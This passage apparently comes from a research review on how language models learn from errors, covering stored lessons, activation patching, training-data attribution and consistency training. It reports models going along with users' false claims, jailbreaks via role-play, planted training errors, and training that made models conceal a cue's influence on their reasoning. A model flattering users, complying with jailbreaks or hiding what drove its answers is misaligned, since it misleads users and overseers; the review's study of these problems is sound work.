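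Part of the advantage comes from retrying. If an attempt with an adapter fails, Self-Direction removes the adapter and tries once more. It recovered 28 failures on GAIA, seven of them on this last attempt. The adapters recovered the other 21 of the 101 initial failures, or 20.8 percent, while the skills file recovered 18.1 percent. Storing a lesson in an adapter may therefore be only slightly better than writing it down on this test.

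However, written lessons take up space in the prompt, and the examples generated from the 101 failures would fill about 362,000 tokens, more than the model's prompt can hold. Training one adapter on all the lessons together also worked less well than keeping them separate, recovering at most 16.7 percent of the failures.

To test whether the lessons lasted, Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the agent had previously failed, drawn from GAIA and two other benchmarks, and ran each one three more times. The agent had up to two attempts each time.

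| Method | Solved at the first new encounter | Solved at all three |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying | 42 of 185 | 18 of 185 |
| Self-Direction | 52 of 185 | 35 of 185 |

Corrections lasted more often with a saved lesson, but four-fifths of the original failures still had no reliable fix. This test repeats the same tasks, so it measures whether a correction persists, not whether it carries over to other tasks.

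To test adapters on new tasks, the researchers trained 28 of them on failures from the easiest level of GAIA and used them on 86 harder questions. The model solved 35 of these questions at the first attempt and 44 with the adapters. A second attempt without any lesson would have brought the total to 37. In another test, three adapters trained on business operations tasks helped the agent solve three of the six workflow tasks it had failed, but six tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

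These results suggest that some lessons apply beyond the task they came from. But the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and category, not by reasoning pattern. A lesson such as "check the file before answering" would help with many tasks without changing a faulty rule of inference.

The choice of lesson also matters. Software selected each adapter by comparing the new task's description with those of earlier tasks. When the researchers instead loaded the adapter from the least similar task, the agent solved only 9.6 percent of the GAIA tasks it had previously failed, fewer than it solved with a plain second attempt.

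Self-Direction reduces this risk by always making the first attempt without an adapter, so a lesson can't spoil a task that the model would have solved anyway. But the original reasoning pattern still produces the first answer. The lesson is used only after a person or an automatic check finds that answer wrong, so unnoticed errors aren't corrected.

### How stored lessons cause new errors

An agent that misunderstands why it failed can save that misunderstanding as advice. In an example from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the airline does not accept for changes. The agent wrongly concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, then stores advice to reorder them and try again.

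Human reviewers checked lessons that an agent had drawn from online retail tasks. When the agent had reflected on a single attempt of its own, 22 percent of the lessons presented an error of this kind as correct. Zhu and colleagues reduced this to 5 percent with a method called EDV (execute, distil, verify). Two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons, and the software stores a lesson only if the first two models both approve it. In a separate test, this approval step rejected 88 percent of the wrong lessons but also 18 percent of the correct ones.

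To test whether wrong lessons affect behaviour, the researchers chose new retail tasks for which the software had retrieved a lesson known to be wrong. They ran these tasks 60 times with the lesson, 60 times without it and 60 times with a corrected version.

| Lesson in the prompt | Runs that repeated the error (%) | Runs that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 40 |
| None | 30 | 55 |
| Corrected | 20 | 65 |

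The wrong lesson clearly did harm. The agent did better with the corrected lesson than with no lesson, so telling a model about a mistake can change what it does on a later task. But the difference is only six runs out of 60, and the agent still made the error in a fifth of the runs where its prompt included the correct advice.

Correct lessons can also become faulty as an agent revises them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. The model had already solved all 19 without any stored lessons. It was then given the correct solutions one puzzle at a time and revised its collection of lessons after each. With these lessons in its prompt, it solved only about 54 percent of the same puzzles.

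Some decline was likely, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had just got right. A fairer comparison used ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, where average accuracy fell from 58.5 percent without lessons to 38.5 percent after ten rounds of rewriting them. When GPT-5.4 instead wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every one, so the damage came mainly from the repeated rewriting.

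Zhang and colleagues found several ways this happens. The model combined lessons from puzzles that followed different rules, and it dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a simulated household, for example, lessons about putting an object somewhere interfered with tasks that required cleaning the object first. When the model saw only one family of puzzles, its lessons became too narrow instead. They worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

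Keeping the original solutions avoided much of the problem. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2 percent when it rewrote its lessons after every puzzle and 76.6 percent when the software kept the past solutions as examples. It scored 70.0 percent when it could add new lessons but couldn't change the old ones or see them as it wrote.

More capable models have the same difficulty. The researchers gave four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, full control over their stored lessons for 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined. By the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 was still doing better than it had with no lessons.

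### When a principle carries further than a corrected answer

Unlike a corrected answer, a principle can apply to many questions. To measure how well such lessons transfer, Zhu and colleagues tested agents on the customer service tasks that the lessons came from, and separately on new tasks of the same type. The table shows the gains in percentage points over an agent with no lessons. The last column divides one gain by the other, as the transfer ratio does for corrections.

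| Source of the lessons | Gain on the original tasks | Gain on new tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection on one attempt | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| One attempt, with lessons phrased as reusable strategies | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| Comparison of four attempts by one model | 5.9 | 4.7 | 0.80 |
| EDV | 10.2 | 8.7 | 0.85 |

Reflecting on a single attempt barely helped with new tasks. Lessons based on several attempts carried over much better, probably because comparing the attempts helps separate the causes of a failure from incidental details.

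These ratios are rough because the gains are averaged over all tasks, including those the agent could already do. New tasks of the same type also fall under the same company rules, so a lesson that states the airline's policy on travel certificates will help with many reservations by supplying a missing fact, without correcting a faulty way of reasoning.

The level of detail also matters. In *Procedural Memory Distillation*, Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) stored three kinds of material as a model practised: its full attempts at each problem, lessons about that problem, and principles drawn from groups of similar problems. Principles apply to more problems than full attempts do, but they preserve less of the evidence and can become vague. The researchers used this material to guide further training, so the finished model didn't need the stored text. Training with lessons and principles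 together gave the best results.

Qwen3-8B scored 77.2 percent on science questions after training with the stored material, a modest gain over the 74.4 percent it scored after similar training without it. Telling the model what it had learned, by placing the material in the prompt without changing the weights, raised its score only from 47.9 to 54.0 percent, much less than training did.

Whether a principle would help also depends on what caused the error. Suppose a user tells a model, "A capital is often not the country's most famous city, so consider where the government sits." This could correct the answer for Turkey if the model has learned that Ankara is the seat of government but tends to name Istanbul as the capital. If the model lacks that fact, only supplying it will help.

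Principles should help most with faulty inferences, where the question already contains the necessary information. For example, the principle "The absence of a sign rules out a cause only if that cause always produces the sign" would correct the mistaken conclusion about the aneurysm without any new medical fact.

Even a well-stated principle helps only if it is in the prompt when it applies. Self-Direction looks for earlier tasks with similar descriptions, but cases that share a reasoning pattern may have nothing else in common. The principle from the aneurysm case also applies to a mechanic who rules out a faulty fuel pump because an engine makes no unusual noise. A search for similar wording would probably never retrieve a lesson about brain scans for a question about cars.

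## How can one find out which pattern produced an error?

The right remedy for an error depends on its source, which can't be identified from the wrong answer alone. A model that memorised a false sentence about Australia's capital and a model that always names a country's most famous city would both answer "Sydney". Researchers can look for the source by changing the text the model reads, changing values inside the network as it answers, or searching the training data for the examples that led to the error. All three methods can produce a convincing but wrong diagnosis, so the controls matter as much as the main result.

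### Changing the text

Suppose a model writes that Australia's capital is Sydney and adds that the parliament overlooks the harbour. The model may have learned the right answer but, after writing "Sydney", added a false detail consistent with it. Earlier research found models backing up an early wrong answer with claims they rejected when asked about them separately. If that happened here, replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" and letting the model continue should lead to an accurate continuation.

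Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, ran this test with two controls. They put 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong, to GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. In 128 of the 600 answers, the model stated a wrong fact and then based at least one further claim on it. They dropped 17 of these because the model had hedged or refused. ALLaM, the smallest model, gave 72 of the remaining 111.

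They then did three things with each answer:

- They cut it off at the first wrong fact, inserted the right one and had the model continue.
- They did the same with a different wrong fact, as if replacing "Sydney" with "Melbourne".
- They asked the question again on its own, with no earlier answer in the prompt.

Two annotators, who did not know which version they were reading, counted the later claims that a reference contradicted or did not support.

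Inserting the right fact cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5 to 48.1 percent, more than the 20-point drop that the researchers had decided in advance would count as a success. This drop doesn't by itself confirm the diagnosis, because inserting a different wrong fact worked just as well. Among the 97 answers that the models continued in both versions, 45.4 percent contained a later error after the right fact and 39.2 percent after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. When asked the question on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of 111 cases, so it is very unlikely that they knew the right fact and were suppressing it.

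The later errors may have become rarer because changing the fact removed the basis for claims that built on it. Or some of those claims may have been separate inventions that a fresh continuation happened to avoid. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers had selected answers in which the model built on its error, so almost any new continuation might look better. The median continuation was 28 or 29 words long in every version, so the drop in errors was not simply due to shorter text.

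Without the controls, a developer might have trained these models to reconsider their early statements, even though their main problem was not knowing the facts. The result doesn't rule out the original diagnosis in other settings, because SimpleQA asks about obscure facts and the earlier research used facts that the models knew.

The same method can test for a misleading cue, by asking a question with and without the suspect text. In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues placed false statements, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among unrelated true ones. They tested small models that had not been trained to follow instructions. When given the longer texts, all the transformers with at least 410 million weights repeated the falsehood at least 93 percent of the time, even on facts they had answered correctly without the text. Some of these errors came from following the prompt,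 which asked for answers based only on the text. But the result shows that a wrong answer reveals little about stored knowledge when the prompt contains the same error.

A model may also go along with a user's error that it can recognise. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first on their own and then inside routine writing tasks. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3 percent of the claims when they appeared alone, but went along with 89.6 percent of those same claims inside a task. That second rate was 31.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.3 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus, the lowest of the eight.

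These rates probably overstate what a single request would produce, because the researchers wrote up to ten versions of the task for each claim and the instructions discouraged unrequested comments. Still, a model that writes a leaflet about "Sydney, Australia's capital" on request may not need its knowledge of Australia corrected. Asking it directly for the capital would be a simple check.

Chen and colleagues also examined the internal vectors of Qwen3.5-9B, using 134 false claims that it corrected when they appeared alone but accepted when they appeared in a task. The vectors for the false words were nearly identical in the two settings, with cosine similarities above 0.99, and the model assigned the words about the same probability in both. The researchers conclude that the model registers the error in both settings. This evidence is suggestive, but a network's vectors can be very similar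 even for unrelated text, and a model can also assign a low probability to a true but unusual statement. The model's answer to a direct question is better evidence that it has the fact.

### Looking inside the network

Changing the text can show that an answer depends on a word or a cue, but not which part of the network uses it. Activation patching tests this by moving internal values from one run of the model to another. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it to study how Llama 3 8B and three other models do simple arithmetic:

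1. Run the model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on another prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", but replace one component's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the answer moves from 158, the right answer to the second prompt, towards 38, the right answer to the first.
4. Repeat this for every component and many pairs of prompts.

If r is the original answer (158) and r′ the other one (38), the effect of a replacement is

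E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* the probability after it. Suppose a replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and halves that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are then 2 and 1, and E is 1.5. A component with no influence on the answer has an E of zero.

A large effect shows that the component matters for the difference between these two prompts. It doesn't show what the component calculates, or that the model needs it for every sum. Meng and colleagues used a closely related method called causal tracing, which scrambles and restores names, to choose where ROME edits a network.

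Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, where feed-forward blocks in the middle and late layers produce the answer. When they replaced the output of everything outside this circuit with its average value, the circuit still accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance by their measure. Each feed-forward block is made up of neurons, single units that contribute to the block's output when their input matches a certain pattern. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for accurate arithmetic.

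Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to even numbers, digit patterns or two identical numbers. No single rule gives the answer, but many small contributions together can make the right number the most likely. Software matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one such rule.

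To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on sums where that rule applied, and by less on other sums. The model still solved many of the affected sums because other rules also supported the right answer.

The researchers compared 50 sums that such a model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The incorrect sums had more applicable neurons on average, so a missing rule does not seem to explain the errors, but those neurons favoured the right answer slightly less. An error of this kind has no single faulty rule behind it, so there may be no single pattern to fix. The famous-city habit could likewise come from many weak associations between countries and their large cities instead of one rule about fame.

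The researchers chose the categories of rules themselves, and a different set might describe the same neurons equally well. The models also treated numbers such as 226 as single units of text and answered without writing out any steps. A model that reads digits separately or writes out its steps could use another method.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether the same neurons work when a problem is written in a different form. A model can solve a problem in one form and fail in another. Llama 3 8B solved 96.9 percent of a set of multiplications when they were written as Python code, 75.4 percent when they were written in symbols and 65.3 percent when they were written as word problems.

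The researchers identified the important neurons separately for each form and found a small group that all three shared. Switching this group off damaged performance in every form, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. They then took problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

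Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit, not from a different circuit. If so, the fault may lie earlier, in how the model reads the problem and passes the numbers on, and changing the arithmetic neurons would be the wrong remedy. But the copied activity may already have contained the answer, because it came from layer 16 onwards and a simple classifier could usually read the answer from the network's vectors by layer 19. The repair may therefore have worked more by copying in the right answer than by restoring the calculation.

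Other errors seem to have a more concentrated source. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied problems that require the same simple step many times. In one task with 50 steps, 78.6 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name. Some attention heads promoted wrong answers across several tasks and types of error, and switching off a single head often restored the right answer. Whether an error has one source or many therefore needs testing in each case.

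### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a developer who has located a fact in a network should edit it there. They used 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributed to recalling it, then edited the fact in different layers with ROME.

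The tracing results barely predicted where an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent.

One reason for caution is that ROME rarely failed. Its average success score was 99 percent at layer 6 and more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. However, the finding also held for other editing methods, for rewordings of the edited fact, and when the researchers tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across these variants, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation.

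Each layer of a transformer adds to the same vector, so a strong enough change in one layer may override what other layers contributed. Hase and colleagues suggest this is why edits work in layers that play little part in recalling the fact. A successful edit therefore cannot confirm where an error came from. If changing layer 6 makes a model say "Canberra" instead of "Sydney", the error may still have come from another layer.

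### Searching the training data

Neither of these methods explains how the model came to have the association or habit in the first place. Ideally, one would remove a training example, train the model again and see whether the error disappeared. Doing this for every example would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. In the form given by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, the influence of a training example z on a behaviour φ is

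I(z, φ) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the list of the trained model's weights.
- φ(θ) is a number that measures the behaviour, for example the log-probability of "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is". ∇φ is its gradient.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on the training example, which is high when the model predicts that example badly. ∇L is its gradient.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes as the weights move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

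The product −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the trained weights would shift if z counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇φ gives the resulting change in the behaviour. With φ defined as above, a positive score means the example made "Sydney" more likely.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A common method, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from much smaller matrices. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses this approximation to score an example's effect on a component inside the network instead of on an output. Leaving H out reduces the score to a product of two gradients, similar to the quantities that predict how far an edit or a training step spreads.

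One weakness of comparing gradients is that they are often similar because two texts share words, so the highest-ranked examples may just look like the question. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple search for shared words traced facts to their training sources at least as well as influence-based methods.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compare internal vectors instead of gradients for all the weights. For each training example and each wrong answer, their method, representation-gradient tracing, joins two vectors into a signature:

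h(z) = [ H_last(z), g_first(z) ]

H_last is the network's internal vector at the end of the prompt, not the Hessian. The gradient g_first shows how to change the internal vector at the start of the answer to make that answer more likely. The score is the cosine between the signatures of the training example and the wrong answer.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned models on 900 ordinary examples and 100 with a planted error. In one set, the symbol for silver was Na instead of Ag, and in another, Korea replaced Canada. The models repeated the errors on 78 to 87 percent of test questions. For the silver errors in Llama 2 7B, 93.9 percent of the method's 100 highest-ranked examples were planted, compared with 34.7 percent for ordinary influence functions. A random ranking would give about 10 percent.

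This is a good result for finding repeated statements of one falsehood, but all the planted examples in a set shared the same wrong word. In one case, the method marked the word "Na" as the influential part of the training text. An example that teaches the same habit with different content, such as a text about Istanbul, might score much lower. The test shows that the method finds planted errors, but it doesn't show whether the method measures how much each one mattered, because the researchers didn't remove the highest-ranked examples and train again.

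Concept Influence comes closer to tracing a pattern. It replaces the probability of a particular answer with the strength of a concept inside the network:

f(x) = ⟨v, a(x)⟩

The vector a(x) is the network's internal state at a chosen layer for prompt x, and v is a direction that represents the concept. For example, v might separate malicious answers from ordinary ones. The score then estimates which training examples would strengthen that concept, regardless of the answer's wording.

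Kowal and colleagues tested their rankings by retraining Qwen2.5-7B on selected parts of four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was flawed, with flaws such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Fine-tuning on such narrow material can make a model malicious on unrelated topics. Removing the highest-ranked examples made the retrained model less malicious, and the reduction was larger when Concept Influence ranked the examples than when ordinary influence functions did. Training only on the top 10 to 20 percent could make the model more malicious than training on the whole dataset. This is stronger evidence than finding planted examples, because it shows that the selected data changed the model's behaviour.

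The researchers also tried a score that measures only how strongly the concept appears in each training example. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. The faster score worked well when the training text resembled the malicious answers, but sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were mathematics problems with mistakes in them. A fast search by similarity may therefore miss cases where a pattern has spread from one subject to another.

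Concept Influence also needs a direction for the pattern, so it can only investigate patterns that someone already suspects. It was tested on broad traits (malice and a tendency to flatter), but not on a rule of inference. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) start from a behaviour instead of a single direction. They fitted a simple formula that uses 75 internal features to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, then estimated how each of 200 training examples would change the formula.

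On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the formula correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Its advantage was larger on a balanced set of harmful requests, where it was right 63.9 percent of the time and guessing would have been right 50 percent. Tracing training data to a description of a pattern can only be as reliable as the description, and here the description left out most of what determined the model's refusals.

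### Is it a habit or one wrong association?

The table applies these methods to the model that names Sydney. It compares the results one would expect if the error came from a single wrong association with those one would expect if it came from the famous-city habit.

| Test | Single wrong association | Famous-city habit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for other capitals | Mostly right answers | Istanbul, Lagos and Zurich |
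| Reword the question about Australia | The error may disappear in some wordings | The error usually remains |
| Describe an invented country | No steady preference for its famous city | Names its famous city |
| Switch off the components that favour "Sydney" | Mainly changes the answer about Australia | Also changes answers about other countries |
| Remove influential training text and retrain | Text that calls Sydney the capital matters most | Text about other countries matters too |

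Asking about other capitals is the easiest test. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used 248 pairs of countries and capitals to study how models handle false statements in a prompt, and a similar list would work here. If the model makes many more errors where the most famous city is not the capital, and usually names that city, that makes it more likely that the original error came from a habit of naming the most famous city. But the model could have memorised several separate mistakes, because people sometimes make the same ones when writing about Turkey or Nigeria.

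Rewording the prompt helps identify the cause of an error mainly when the error disappears. In an experiment by Jang and colleagues, a model that had learned invented capitals from one form of sentence completed "I know that the capital of X is" correctly for 98.7 percent of them, but "X's capital is" for only 3.9 percent. A model that gives Sydney as Australia's capital only in wordings close to one sentence has probably memorised that sentence. An error that persists through every rewording could still come from a single association, learned from more varied text.

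Asking about an invented country is the most decisive test because the model can't have memorised its capital. The prompt could describe Marun as a famous port with an opera house and Tesk as a quiet inland town, then ask which is the capital. The researcher should also swap the two descriptions and change their order, to check that the answer depends on fame and not on the position of a name. This control has the same purpose as the second wrong fact in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues.

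Choosing Marun would not be a mistake here, because most countries' largest cities are their capitals and the prompt contains no better clue. The next version should add that the parliament and ministries are in Tesk. A model that still answers "Marun" is giving fame more weight than better evidence. If it switches to Tesk, it may be relying on fame only when it lacks other information, and supplying the missing fact could correct its error about Australia. Asking separately where Australia's parliament sits would show whether the model already has that fact.

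Tests inside the network could then check whether the model treats real countries the same way. When Saynova and colleagues applied causal tracing to different kinds of answers, they found that memorised facts depended mainly on feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, as in earlier work. Guesses and answers based on surface cues depended more on late feed-forward blocks at the end of the prompt. If the answer "Sydney" depends on the late blocks, that is some evidence of a habit, but not proof. The study's results are typical of whole groups of prompts, and its cues were things like the sound of a name, not a city's fame.

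The layer-by-layer measurements by Hu and colleagues are also suggestive, because OLMo-2 13B's temporary preference for the wrong city did not appear for 20 places, such as France, where no other city rivals the capital. These measurements don't show which components cause the preference. A more direct test would be to switch off the components that favour "Sydney" and then ask for the capital of Turkey. If the habit consists of many weak associations, as arithmetic seems to, the answers about Australia and Turkey may share only some of those components.

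In a search of the training data, sentences that mention both Australia and Sydney would probably rank high under either explanation, because they share words with the question. A better search would exclude every text about Australia and look for examples that make both "Sydney" and "Istanbul" more likely. Retraining a small model without those examples would then show whether they mattered. If its answer about Australia changed even though it had seen the same text about Australia, a single wrong association could not be the whole explanation.

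## Which kinds of training change the pattern itself?

Training can change a reasoning pattern if it covers many varied cases in which the model gets no reward for following the pattern. In one of the clearest experiments, training a model to ignore one misleading cue removed most of that cue's effect on new questions and reduced the effect of other cues by about a third. Much of this research is about cues in the prompt, because a researcher can add or remove a cue and measure its effect.

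### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it responds without the cue. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo in three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without any cue and save its response, including its reasoning.
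2. Add a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. Pick the suggested option at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response when it reads the question with the cue.

The training minimises the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log π(y | x)

where x is a question with the cue, y is the saved response, and π(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives that response. The sum runs over the training examples. Picking the option at random means that the suggestion is sometimes right, so the model can't learn that suggestions are always wrong.

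This method doesn't require knowing the right answers, which makes it easy to apply, but it removes only the errors that the cue causes. If the model wrongly answers "Sydney" without any cue, the training teaches it to keep giving that answer.

The researchers trained the model on one cue, a user's suggested answer, then tested it on different sets of questions with that cue and eight others. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. A control model received the same amount of training on its own responses to questions without cues. All figures are in percentage points.

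| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A wrong answer already in the model's own turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| A worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| A black square that marked the right answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
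| Examples of bets whose outcomes matched the odds | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight other cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, the figures show how often the model changed its answer.

The training reduced the effect of the trained cue on new questions by 86 percent, and the effect of the other cues by 37 percent on average. This means it nearly removed the narrow pattern of giving the answer that the user suggests, but only weakened the wider pattern of letting something irrelevant in the prompt sway the answer.

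Dividing 37 by 86 gives a ratio of 0.43. Some of the improvement came from fine-tuning of any kind, since the control's figures also fell, by 28 and 12 percent. Subtracting these leaves 58 and 25 percent, and the ratio is still 0.43. Measured in percentage points, the ratio would be 0.8, because the other cues had larger effects to begin with. The proportional figures are therefore a fairer comparison.

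The results also varied widely around the average. The training cut the effect of a wrong worked example by 71 percent, but reduced the effect of the order of the options no more than the control did. Chua and colleagues suggest that the effect of order is harder to reduce because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore. Every prompt also has to list the options in some order, so this kind of consistency training can't target the effect directly.

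The model didn't learn to disregard irrelevant features in general. Across ten wordings of the same question, its answers varied as much as the control's and slightly more than before training. The training also lowered accuracy from 52.4 to 45.0 percent on tasks that deliberately require repeating a user's mistake.

### Matching internal states or rates

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request, for example by wrapping it in a role-play. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to wrapped requests as it responded to plain ones, which cut the jailbreak success rate on one test set from 67.8 to 2.9 percent.

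The researchers also introduced a version that matches internal vectors instead of responses. Its loss is

L(θ) = Σ ‖h(x) − h₀(x₀)‖²

where h₀(x₀) is the original model's vector for the clean prompt and h(x) is the vector of the model in training for the prompt with the cue. The loss averages this squared distance over the network's layers and over the text that the two prompts share at the end. This version also made models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. It stopped fewer jailbreaks, but rarely made a model refuse harmless requests.

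In Gemma 3 4B, training on responses taught the model to respond similarly to the prompts with and without the cue, but it moved the internal vectors for the two prompts further apart. A model can therefore learn to give the answer it would have given without the cue and still process the question differently when the cue is present. Training on the vectors instead hardly changed the probability of the clean response.

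Training a model to match whole responses can also hide the cue's remaining influence. The saved response never mentions the cue, because the model wrote it without seeing one, so the training discourages mentioning the cue as well as following it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked at questions where adding a cue still switched a model's answer to the suggested one. After standard consistency training, both models they tested mentioned the cue much less often in these cases. Control models trained only on clean prompts showed no such drop. The training therefore made it harder to tell from a model's reasoning that the cue had changed its answer.

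Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the final choice. The model answers each training question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. If p is the share of answers that match the suggestion when the cue is present, and p₀ is the share when it is absent, response i to the prompt with the cue earns

rᵢ = −(p − p₀)(Tᵢ − p)

where Tᵢ is 1 if the response chooses the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model chooses that answer 40 percent of the time with the cue and 5 percent without it. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. Once the two rates are equal, every response earns zero. The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning mentions.

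The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B with one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on very hard questions with that cue and five others. Rate matching reduced the trained cue's influence less than standard consistency training did. It reduced the other cues' influence equally well on Llama and better on GPT-OSS, where the standard method brought no significant average improvement. After training, both models mentioned the other cues about as often as before or more often, but GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less.

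Rate matching used only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for the standard method. But it required more computing because it used 256 responses to each question, more than 16,000 in total. Some of the measured switches may also be due to chance, because a model guessing at hard questions often changes its answer between attempts.

The method can also pull the rates for several versions of a question towards their average, so it doesn't need a clean prompt. In the invented country of Marun and Tesk, Marun could be the famous port in one version and Tesk in the other, with the parliament in Tesk in both. The training would push the model to name Tesk equally often in both versions. The answer would then no longer depend on which city is famous, but it could still be wrong.

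### Making a cue worthless

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait nobody meant to reward if it tends to accompany high-reward answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts. The selection part depends on the covariance between the trait and reward, and the transmission part covers changes in the trait itself. The experiment tracked features inside a model as it trained on school mathematics problems, with the transmission part held at zero. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker, although the size of the change varied.

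This suggests a way to remove a model's dependence on a cue, which is to make following the cue useless for earning reward. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, call their method Epistemic Independence Training. It adds claims such as "90% of people choose B" to questions with two possible answers. The claim supports the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the model earns:

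| | Claim supports the wrong answer | Claim supports the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers correctly | 1 + γ₁ | 1 |
| Model answers wrongly | −γ₁ | −γ₂ |

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that the researchers choose. The model earns a bonus for resisting a wrong claim, but not for agreeing with a right one.

They trained Qwen3-4B on questions about mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, then tested it on biology, computer science, economics and health. They also trained another version on data in which every claim supported the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of test answers that stayed the same when a claim was added.

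| Training | Claim supports the wrong answer | Claim supports the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 90.4 |
| Only misleading claims | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Balanced claims | 80.0 | 89.7 |

The model that saw only misleading claims had apparently learned to reject the answer that most people supposedly chose. That rule always works on its training data, but it made the model more likely to abandon a right answer when told that most people chose it. With balanced claims, neither following nor rejecting them works reliably, so the model has to work out the answer. Training on balanced claims raised accuracy from 70.1 to 83.3 percent when the claim was wrong.

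Balance alone wasn't enough. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the trained model behaved like the original. One possible reason is that the pressure against following wrong claims partly cancels the pressure towards following right ones, so an existing habit survives. The additional rewards and penalties shift the overall pressure against that habit.

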